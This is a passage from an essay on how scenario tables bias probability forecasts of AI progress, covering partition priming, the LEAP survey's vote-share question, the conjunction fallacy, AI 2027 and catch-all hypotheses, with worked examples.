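The original samples were small: 41 people saw one wording of the first set of questions and 53 saw the other. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) reports repeats of four of the experiments with 603 Americans. The effect was generally weaker but mostly still there. For the hottest day, the medians were 24% and 15%. When participants judged a job candidate's chances after reading part of a recommendation letter, the medians were 70% with the yes-or-no wording and 50% with wording that drew attention to ten candidates.

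Two results did not replicate. The wording made no clear difference to answers about which of 30 companies' shares would do best, or to a choice between two bets. In the original, 23% of participants chose the riskier bet with one wording and 11% with the other. In the replication, 21% and 24% did. But unlike the original, the replication did not pay out on the bets and asked each person the questions from all four experiments.

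Fox and Robert Clemen studied something closer to a scenario table. They asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise assessing probabilities, how many members the society would have in five years. Each respondent divided 100% probability among five ranges. Half were given "more than 1,000" as a single range, while the other half were given four ranges above 1,000. The median probability given to more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

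In another experiment, business students who had studied probability and decision trees forecast the year-end values of two stock indexes by dividing 100% among four ranges for each index. For some students, one range covered all values up to 4,000, while for others, three ranges did. For the NASDAQ, which the students knew fairly well, the median probability assigned to a value up to 4,000 was 25% with one range and 50% with three. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, the medians were 25% and 75%, the same as an equal split among the four ranges.

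Fox and Clemen suggest, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), that people start from an equal split and then adjust it too little. A simple formula expresses the idea. If an event covers k of the n rows in a table, then

judged probability = λ × k/n + (1 − λ) × underlying belief

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the pull of the equal split. If both groups have the same underlying belief, two answers to the same question are enough to work out λ. For the society's membership, the event's share of the rows rose from 1/5 to 4/5, and the answer rose by 15 points. Dividing 0.15 by 0.6 gives a λ of 0.25. The same calculation gives the following:

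| Question | Answer with one row | Answer with several rows | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has over 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ at or below 4,000 | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index at or below 4,000 | 25% | 75% | 1 |

These are rough figures, since they come from group medians, but they show how much knowledge matters.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress 14% on average, so they did not split the probability evenly among the three scenarios. If they felt the pull toward an even split as strongly as the decision analysts did, their underlying belief was about 7.6%, and splitting "rapid" into two rows would have raised its total to about 18%. This is only an illustration, because everyone in the survey saw the same three scenarios. A change of four points would hardly move these economists' growth forecasts, but it would matter much more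 to someone who expects rapid progress to transform the economy.

Among the published AI scenario sets, faster-than-usual progress is one of four scenarios in the OECD's, one of five in the British set and one of three in the appliedAI Institute's. These differences could well lead the same experts to give acceleration a different probability in each set.

### Remedies

Training in probability does not remove the bias, as the decision analysts' answers show. Experience with the subject helps more. In an experiment by Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich, people watched coloured shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each shape or colour had appeared. Their estimates leaned towards a quarter when there were four shapes and towards a half when there were two colours. Showing the objects more slowly and more often reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Nobody can have that sort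 of experience with AI in 2030, so forecasters may be more prone to the bias than when forecasting a familiar index.

In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people's answers depended on how the possibilities were divided, even when they gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. A range could avoid this dependence in principle, because someone with no information could answer "0% to 100%" however the possibilities were divided.

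Asking a yes-or-no question about each scenario doesn't solve the problem either, because it pulls answers towards 50%. With a λ of 0.25, a forecaster who believes that rapid progress has a 20% chance would answer 27.5% to a yes-or-no question and 23.3% in a table with three rows.

Authors can at least avoid adding rows just to give more detail. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would next top a ranking of business schools. People gave this a higher probability when Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford each had their own row, but not when the schools were named within a single option. An AI survey could therefore describe several kinds of rapid progress under one heading, collect a probability for the heading, and ask about the kinds afterwards.

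The remaining approach is to accept biased answers and then correct them. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* that such biases persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, and recommend estimating the bias with a statistical model. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model much like the formula above, with one term for the person's underlying support for an event and another for an equal split.

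A survey team could apply the formula by randomly giving half its respondents one list of scenarios and half another. In the decision analysts' case, the formula implies an underlying belief of about 9% that the society would have more than 1,000 members. This is below both groups' answers because an equal split gives the event at least 20% in both versions. Averaging the two answers would have given 19.5%, further from 9% than the first group's 12%. The correction relies on both groups having the same underlying belief and being equally biased towards an equal split, so it needs large random samples. With a panel of a few dozen experts, chance differences between the halves could easily be larger than the bias.

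## What a scenario's weight is a probability of

Correcting a biased weight is useful only if it is clear what the weight refers to. "Rapid progress, 20%" can mean at least four things. Suppose a forecaster has read a page-long description of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, complete with robot plumbers, prize-winning novels and new cancer cures:

| What the number refers to | Forecaster's answer |
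|---|---|
| Everything in the description comes true | 1% |
| AI matches the best people at most mental work, with or without the plumbing and the novels | 10% |
| The description fits the world better than the two others on the list | 18% |
| The share of an expert panel that will choose it as the best fit | 25% |

These answers are consistent. A future without robot plumbers can still be of the same general kind, and a future in which AI falls short of the best people can still be closer to "rapid" than to "moderate". The last answer is a forecast of votes, while the other three are probabilities of AI outcomes. It is higher still because the forecaster expects some panellists to choose "rapid" even if it isn't the best fit.

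### The LEAP question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which drew on a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy.

In the first round, in summer 2025, the team described slow, moderate and rapid progress in much the same terms as the later survey of economists. They asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030. The institute plans to settle the question in December 2030 by asking the panel, or a similar one, which scenario comes closest to what AI can do by then.

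The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues originally presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, went further and gave a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also treated the figure as the odds experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

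Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the EA Forum in November 2025, argued among other things that the best match among three descriptions need not be a good match. One of the report's authors accepted this point within days and promised to add the qualification.

Bouchard then noticed that the question was about votes. If an election model predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning isn't 55%, and you can't work it out from the vote share alone. The report's author at first defended calling the results probabilities, because the panel's collective judgement was meant to settle the question. The blogger titotal took up the argument, and by early December the institute had changed its wording. The revised report says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

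### Vote shares and chances of winning

Suppose someone is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "moderate". The right answer to the LEAP question is 60%, but the chance that "moderate" will be the most common choice is 100%. Someone else thinks there is a 60% chance that everyone will choose "moderate" and a 40% chance that everyone will choose "rapid". The expected share for "moderate" is again 60%, and its chance of being the most common choice is also 60%.

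The 23% for rapid progress is compatible with an even wider range of chances of coming first. An expert who is sure the votes will split 23%, 28% and 49% gives "rapid" no chance. But a scenario can come first of three with just over a third of the votes, and 0.23 divided by a third is 0.69, so an expert with an expected share of 23% for "rapid" could give it any chance of winning from zero to nearly 69%.

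If people are unsure of the share, their best answer depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute scores this question by squared error. Under that rule, the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be the median share.

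This solves a puzzle that Bouchard raised. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the volcano Eyjafjallajökull will erupt by 2050, and a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has. The share will be close to either 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought the answer should be 100%. That is correct if the penalty is the size of the error, but if the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is 51%. The expected share equals the probability of an eruption because volcanologists will agree on whether one took place, but experts may not agree on whether AI progress was rapid.

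Titotal gives an example with a fallible panel. A forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid", and if it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance. The probability that "rapid" wins is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

The same calculation works for vote shares. Suppose 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would choose it otherwise. The forecaster would then report 36% while believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance. Disagreement within a panel usually raises the reported weights of unlikely scenarios above their probabilities, since these scenarios get some votes even when they don't happen.

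If LEAP's experts answered the question as written, 23% probably overstates how likely they thought rapid progress was. But many of them may have answered a different question. The text, including the three descriptions, ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said afterwards that he had misread it. The report also described the question in more than one way. Nobody can now tell which answers were about votes and which were about AI.

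Ezra Karger, one of the authors, defended asking about the panel. He argued that even if a panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, a researcher can still learn something from that person's forecast of what the other panellists will say, and can reward them for accuracy. Titotal replied that a single number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may trust the panel and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panellists will choose at random.

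Titotal would ask people for their own probabilities and also for a forecast that can be scored, such as the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice. The economists' survey used that example's format. Karger also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this criticism didn't greatly affect them. His point seems fair, since the dispute concerns only one of 18 questions, though it is the one closest to what most readers wanted to know.

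### Whether the slow scenario was too ambitious

Bouchard originally objected to the scenario descriptions themselves. Even in the slow scenario, AI can make a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a major label's, and can do an assistant's well-defined tasks of up to an hour as well as a competent person. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard called this nearly or fully artificial general intelligence (AGI), and later guessed that the chance of it happening by the end of 2030 was well below one in a thousand. The report's author replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

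By late 2026, AI had clearly passed the slow scenario in software. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts this at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR's tasks have checkable answers and many freelance jobs don't, but 27 hours is well above eight. This result does not reach the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days.

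AI has advanced further still in mathematics. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026).

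Bouchard's best remaining case is robots. He noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robotics, expected one around 2035. But both forecasts are for more capable robots than the slow and fussy ones in the slow scenario.

The charge of excessive ambition has therefore failed for software and mathematics, but a related complaint has held up better. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario for that belief except "slow". The 28% covers everything from no progress to somewhat more progress than the scenario describes. Murphy and colleagues summarised the scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", while Bouchard read the same text as near-AGI. Readers who interpret the scenario this differently can give it the same probability and mean different things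 by it.

The report's author defended the short list as a compromise. More scenarios would cover the possibilities better but would tire respondents, and the survey had other questions about AI's overall impact. The team also acknowledged in its instructions that some abilities might advance faster than others, and asked people to choose the scenario that fitted best "in sum". If AI in 2030 excels at mathematics but its robots are still clumsy, the result will depend on how much importance each panellist gives to robots.

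Bouchard also suspected that an ambitious lowest option made people expect more progress. LEAP used only one version of the list, so its results can't show how large this effect was. Bouchard cited a survey the institute published in 2023, in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. The report's author thought this gap had more to do with the difficulty of expressing tiny probabilities, but agreed that wording matters and said the team was testing its effects.

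### What later LEAP rounds add

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This question is also about votes, but its outcome is yes or no, so the answers are probabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039.

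Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying their probabilities by 80% gives an unconditional chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians.

The institute's definition of AGI requires a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses the best human minds and workers at no more than human cost, so a world that fitted that description would almost certainly have AGI. The probability of such a world by 2030 should then be no higher than that of AGI, which on these answers is below 20% even in 2038. The earlier 23% is therefore hard to read as the chance that the rapid description comes true. The experts had not become more sceptical between the two rounds.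 On a scale of technological impact that runs up to 10, the average forecast for AI in 2040 among experts who took part in both rounds rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

The next two rounds included forecasts conditional on the slow and rapid scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

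Using these numbers in a mixture requires weights that refer to the same events as the conditions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that the rapid description comes true almost in full, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a further 10% chance that "rapid" is only the closest match, with a 5% risk. Together these futures contribute 0.04 × 10% + 0.10 × 5%, or 0.9 percentage points, to the total risk. Multiplying the full 14% by the 10% risk would instead give 1.4 points, and using LEAP's 23% as the weight would give 2.3.

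### Why detail can make a story seem likelier

A description can't be more probable than its least likely part. If a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that robots will be able to fix the plumbing in any home in the world by 2030, the complete rapid description has a probability of at most 2%, however likely the rest of it is. An AI that can do one of the things described is more likely to be able to do the others, so the whole description is more probable than it would be if its parts were independent, but still at most 2%.

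People often judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller." This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

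Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem and is closer to scenario forecasting. In 1982 they asked people at a forecasting congress, mostly professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together, more than three times as high.

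Each analyst in this experiment saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. The first group should have allowed for an invasion along with every other possible cause, but may have thought of too few. Detailed scenarios can therefore help a forecaster notice a route to an outcome, but it is a mistake to give the scenario a higher probability than the outcome it leads to.

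### What the authors of *AI 2027* thought likely

In an August 2026 AXRP interview, Eli Lifland said the team had hoped to reach a wide audience, and that a scenario feels more pressing or real to readers than an abstract argument. Detail helps make the story persuasive, but it also makes the story less probable. The team also wanted to give other people something specific to disagree with.

Lifland distinguished the main points of *AI 2027* from its details. The team tried to write what they thought most likely about the timing, whether the AIs' goals would conflict with human ones, and how far the government would get involved. They then filled in many details that they knew were improbable. Anyone who gives the scenario a weight therefore needs to specify whether it is the probability of the main points or of the whole text.

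The year in the title, 2027, was about Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. The team's numerical forecasts influenced the order and spacing of some milestones, but Lifland said that the timing forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning and that they had not derived the plot from them.

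The team thought the race ending was more likely than the slowdown ending. They added the slowdown partly to work out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

Lifland also thought the story probably contained too few strange events. In his example, a strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, so the chance of none over five years, or 60 months, is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. The chance of exactly one, in a particular month, is about 0.5%, so the story with no strange events is about 32 times as likely as any single story with one. But the 60 possible stories with one strange event, one for each month, together have a 30% chance, and the chance of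 two or more strange events is 54%.

A writer who wants a typical future would therefore include one or two surprises, even though each makes the story less likely to come true as written. Lifland said the team should perhaps have sampled more surprises, but that critics could then pick out a bizarre event and say, probably correctly, that it won't happen.

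## Outcomes that no scenario lists

A forecaster can allow for surprises without naming them by adding a single row to the table that covers every future the other rows leave out. Published scenario sets rarely have such a row. The appliedAI Institute, for example, gives no weight to futures outside its three scenarios.

Suppose the ministry's forecaster gives slow, steady and fast progress probabilities of 27%, 45% and 18%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that none of the three descriptions will fit. Dividing each weight by 0.9 produces the 30%, 50% and 20% in the original table. These add up to 100% because the division moves the ten points for unlisted outcomes to the listed scenarios in proportion to their weights, adding three points to slow, five to steady and two to fast.

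The 14.5% chance of high unemployment is then conditional on one of the three scenarios happening. Using it as an unconditional forecast assumes that high unemployment is equally likely in the listed futures and in the unlisted ones taken together. That would be a coincidence, especially if the unlisted futures include wars and financial crises.

### The catch-all

Philosophers call the extra row the catch-all. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon attributes the name to the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony. Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles. The two theories were incompatible, but both could be false, so a complete list needed a third hypothesis, that neither was right.

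Shimony argued in *Vindication* that scientists should keep an open mind by giving any seriously proposed hypothesis a high enough initial probability to have a chance of being accepted. Nobody can assign probabilities individually to hypotheses that nobody has proposed, but a catch-all hypothesis reserves some probability for them. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) report in *New Theory about Old Evidence* that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability.

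The ministry's forecaster can work out what fast progress would do to jobs, but not what "something else" would do, because the catch-all has no definite content. This also makes it difficult to learn from evidence. To update a hypothesis, a Bayesian needs its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. A catch-all for undiscovered theories of light has no clear likelihood, because it includes some theories that would have predicted a given experiment's result with certainty and others that would have ruled it out. Salmon concludes that estimating the catch-all's likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science.

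Statisticians debated how to handle unlisted hypotheses in a discussion published in 1962, which Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces. Leonard Savage proposed completing any list with "something else", whose probability he thought was usually "definitely very small". George Barnard asked how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. Dennis Lindley replied that he could leave a probability of ε for new hypotheses and treat his other probabilities as conditional on there being nothing new, but Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1.

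Barnard also objected that probabilities conditional on different lists of scenarios aren't comparable. Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of high unemployment at 20%, given that one of the scenarios on their own list happens. If one forecaster is 95% sure that something on their list will happen and the other is only 60% sure, a ministry shouldn't treat the two forecasts alike.

Salmon avoids the problem by comparing two theories at a time. The ratio of their probabilities depends only on their starting probabilities and likelihoods, so the catch-all drops out. This is enough to choose the better of two theories, but a forecast of unemployment has to cover every future, including those in which both theories are wrong.

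### How much the catch-all can change

Let e be the weight on the catch-all, p the event's probability given that one of the listed scenarios happens, and q its probability in the catch-all. By the law of total probability,

P(X) = (1 − e)p + eq

Nobody knows q, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the event's probability lies between (1 − e)p and (1 − e)p + e.

For the ministry, p is 14.5% and e is 10%, so the chance of high unemployment is between 13.05% and 23.05%. The width of this range equals the weight on the catch-all, so further work on the three listed scenarios will not reduce it. For rare events, the range can be much wider than p itself. If p were 2%, the range with the same catch-all would be 1.8% to 11.8%.

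The formula can still help with a decision. If the ministry plans to expand its unemployment fund when the risk exceeds 20%, it should do so only if q is above 69.5%. The ministry may find it easier to judge whether unlisted futures are that bad for jobs than to give q an exact value.

A small weight on the catch-all may also grow. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of contamination if the kitchen is careful and 20% if it is careless. All five tests come back positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and 0.032% for a careless one, so if she started with equal probabilities, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. She then realizes that the test strips may have been contaminated.

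Suppose she had initially set aside 1% for anything she had overlooked. The final probability that the kitchen is careless could then range from 1.6%, if five positive tests were certain under this catch-all, to nearly 100%, if they were impossible. When the evidence is very unlikely under every listed hypothesis, the catch-all's probability can rise from 1% to more than 98%.

Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain why certain gases block very precise wavelengths and let neighbouring ones through. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all hypothesis that neither theory was right looked very strong by then. Similarly, if AI develops in a way that none of the listed scenarios made likely, a forecaster has a reason to give the catch-all more weight, even before working out what the list is missing.

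### Why people give it too little

A fault tree sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, the last of which is often "all other problems". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to divide 100 cases of a car failing to start among such branches. One group saw a tree with seven branches, and another saw the same tree with three of them missing. The last column below shows the first group's answers for the four remaining branches, rescaled to total 100%.

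| Cause | Full tree | Shortened tree | Full tree, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | – |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | – | – |

In the shortened tree, faults in the starting and ignition systems and vandalism all count as "all other problems". The share assigned to that branch should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. The second group's answers are almost what deleting three rows and rescaling the rest would give. When three different branches were missing, the share for "all other problems" should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. Experienced mechanics did better, but they too moved only about half of the missing failures to "all other problems".

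Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes they can't see on the list, they may be unsure what belongs under "all other", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. That trust can be sensible, since a mechanic's list probably does include the main reasons why cars don't start. Readers have less reason to trust a list of AI futures, because nobody has observed and recorded many AI transitions.

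Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a more general account. It holds that people judge the *description* of an event by how much support comes to mind for it. If s(A) and s(B) are the support for descriptions A and B, the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually think of more support for an event when its parts are named than when it is described in general terms. Suppose the listed scenarios have a support of 14 and "something else" has a support of 3, though it includes three possibilities that would each have a support of 2 if named. The judged probability of "something else" is 3/17, or about 18%. Naming the three possibilities raises it to 6/20, or 30%.

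Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. Natural causes received 58% on average. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, they received 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%, which was closer to the true share of more than 90%. Unnatural causes also received more when listed separately, 53% instead of 32%, although their true share is below 10%.

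Listing examples of an event therefore makes people give it more probability, whether or not it deserves more. A survey team could reasonably ask about a few specific outcomes that the scenarios omit, such as a war that stops chip production, to counter the neglect that the fault-tree experiments found. Asking about twenty would probably make the catch-all's probability too high, for much the same reason that splitting a scenario raises its total weight.

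### How large the reserve should be

A forecaster can use past scenario exercises to estimate the probability of an outcome that no scenario lists. If events took a path that no scenario described in three of twelve comparable exercises, the forecaster might set aside 25% for such outcomes. With so few cases, though, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 5% to 57%. The count also depends on who decides whether a scenario "described" what happened, and on how detailed the scenarios are, since a set of broad scenarios will miss less often.

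Ecologists and linguists face a related problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal or word will be of a kind they haven't seen. I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 and credited its main idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose a team collects 50 past events that upset forecasts about technology and sorts them into kinds such as wars, sudden breakthroughs and bans. If six of the kinds occur only once, the estimated chance that the next such event will be of a new kind is 6/50, or 12%. If the team leaves out each event in turn, the other 49 include none of the same kind in exactly six cases, so someone who had seen only those 49 would have met a new kind 12% of the time.

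The estimate assumes that past and future events are drawn independently from the same source. AI may be changing what sorts of surprises are possible, and if so, a record of earlier surprises will give too low a number. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts the events. It is 100% if every event is its own kind, and zero if all of them count as "disruptions". The 12% is the chance that the *next* upsetting event is of a new kind. If it stayed constant over a decade with ten such events, the chance of at least one new kind would be about 72%, although many of these events wouldn't be important enough to take the world outside the listed scenarios.

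Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg started from the possibility that the forecaster's own reasoning is wrong. Their *Probing the Improbable* (2010) discusses arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. Their formula has the same form as the one for the catch-all, but here e is the chance that the argument is flawed and q is the chance of disaster if it is.

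Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If it is, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. Disaster is still unlikely, but nearly all of its probability comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument.

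The same correction changes a forecast in the middle of the range only slightly. If a model gives a milestone a 70% chance, but there is a 10% chance that the model is badly flawed, and the forecaster would put the milestone at 40% in that case, the corrected forecast is 67%. Ord and his colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate roughly how often scientific arguments fail. That rate would be too low for a new model of AI progress, which is much more likely to contain a serious mistake than a published paper is to need retracting. The forecaster also has to find a value for q.

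The best guide to e is probably how far wrong the same forecasters have been before when using similar models. Even that gives only a rough range, which a careful forecaster would carry through to the result.

### When someone thinks of a new possibility

Suppose the ministry's forecaster reads about a blockade that could halt chip production for years, and gives that outcome a probability of 8%. If the table has a catch-all, the 8 points can come from there. The catch-all falls from 10% to 2%, and slow, steady and fast progress keep their 27%, 45% and 18%. Doctors do much the same when a new disease is discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as splitting "some unknown disease" into the new disease and a smaller remainder.

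A forecaster without a catch-all has to take a new scenario's probability from the listed scenarios. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive a rule for this from assumptions about rational choice. All the old probabilities shrink in proportion, so if the new scenario gets 8%, then 30%, 50% and 20% become 27.6%, 46% and 18.4%. The name comes from the contrast with ordinary Bayesian learning, which eliminates possibilities and scales up the rest. One of their examples is Columbus, who could allow for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding an unknown continent.

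In both versions, the probabilities of the old scenarios keep the same ratios to one another. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new scenario should get. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this limit in a passage quoted in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021).

Existing evidence can help to set the weight of a newly added scenario. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, the food inspector works out what probability she would have given to contaminated strips before the tests, then updates it on the test results. If she would have thought contamination as likely as a careless kitchen, it is now 3,125 times as likely. If she would have thought it only a hundredth as likely, it is now about 31 times as likely. So a forecaster who adds a scenario in 2026 should ask how well it would have predicted the past few years, rather than giving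 it a token 1% because it was added late.

The philosopher John Earman worried that each new theory would take its probability from a shrinking reserve, until later theories started with almost none. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the reserve a definite size, and suggest that a humble person might imagine it as extremely close to 1. A forecaster who has to publish a number can't leave the size open. In the ministry's case, a reserve of 2% looks too small, particularly as the forecaster has just discovered that the list lacked a scenario that deserved 8%. It would be reasonable to increase the reserve again by lowering the probabilities of all the named scenarios.

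Keeping the ratios fixed isn't always right, either. Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives two examples with the same structure. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give each of them a 50% chance of being the singer. Then you realize there may be another tenant. The landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, so both lose some probability, and the chance that the singer is a tenant rises above 50%.

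In the second example, you think a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and a 50% chance of landing tails, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. Heads should stay at 50%, and Stonehenge's probability should come out of the lion's. But if heads and the lion had to stay equally likely, as the landlord and Bob did, learning about the new engraving would make heads less likely.

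A forecaster can face the same choice with AI. Suppose the forecaster gave fast progress 20% while considering only larger training runs, and now realizes that AI systems that automate AI research could also produce it. If the 20% was the estimated chance that larger training runs would lead to fast progress, the forecaster should add some probability for the new route. If it came from how often technologies advance that fast for any reason, the forecaster should assign part of the existing 20% to the new route.

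Steele and Stefánsson conclude in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the ratio rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of something new can change how a person understands the old possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, defends a place for such rules by splitting the process into two steps, in which people first work out how the new possibility fits in with the old ones and then assign probabilities. That seems right, and the ministry's forecaster would need to do most of the thinking in the first step.

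### Unknowns in the Automated Coder forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In August 2026, three of its forecasters published both their model's results and their own forecasts, which account for factors the model left out.

Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He cited "unknown unknowns", which he expected to delay the milestone, and some specific factors. Several of those factors, including new evidence about AI's research judgement and higher expected spending on computing, suggested an earlier date. The unknowns and other reasons for delay may therefore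 have lowered his figures by more than the net ten points.

Halstead didn't say how likely he thought it was that the model was wrong. It is still possible to ask what catch-all would produce his numbers. With a weight of 20% on it, and chances of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035 within it, the sums are

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Other combinations work equally well. If "nearly 90%" counts as 90%, the chances within a catch-all of weight e have to be 70% − 10%/e by 2030 and 90% − 10%/e by 2035:

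| Weight on the catch-all | Chance by 2030 within it | Chance by 2035 within it |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

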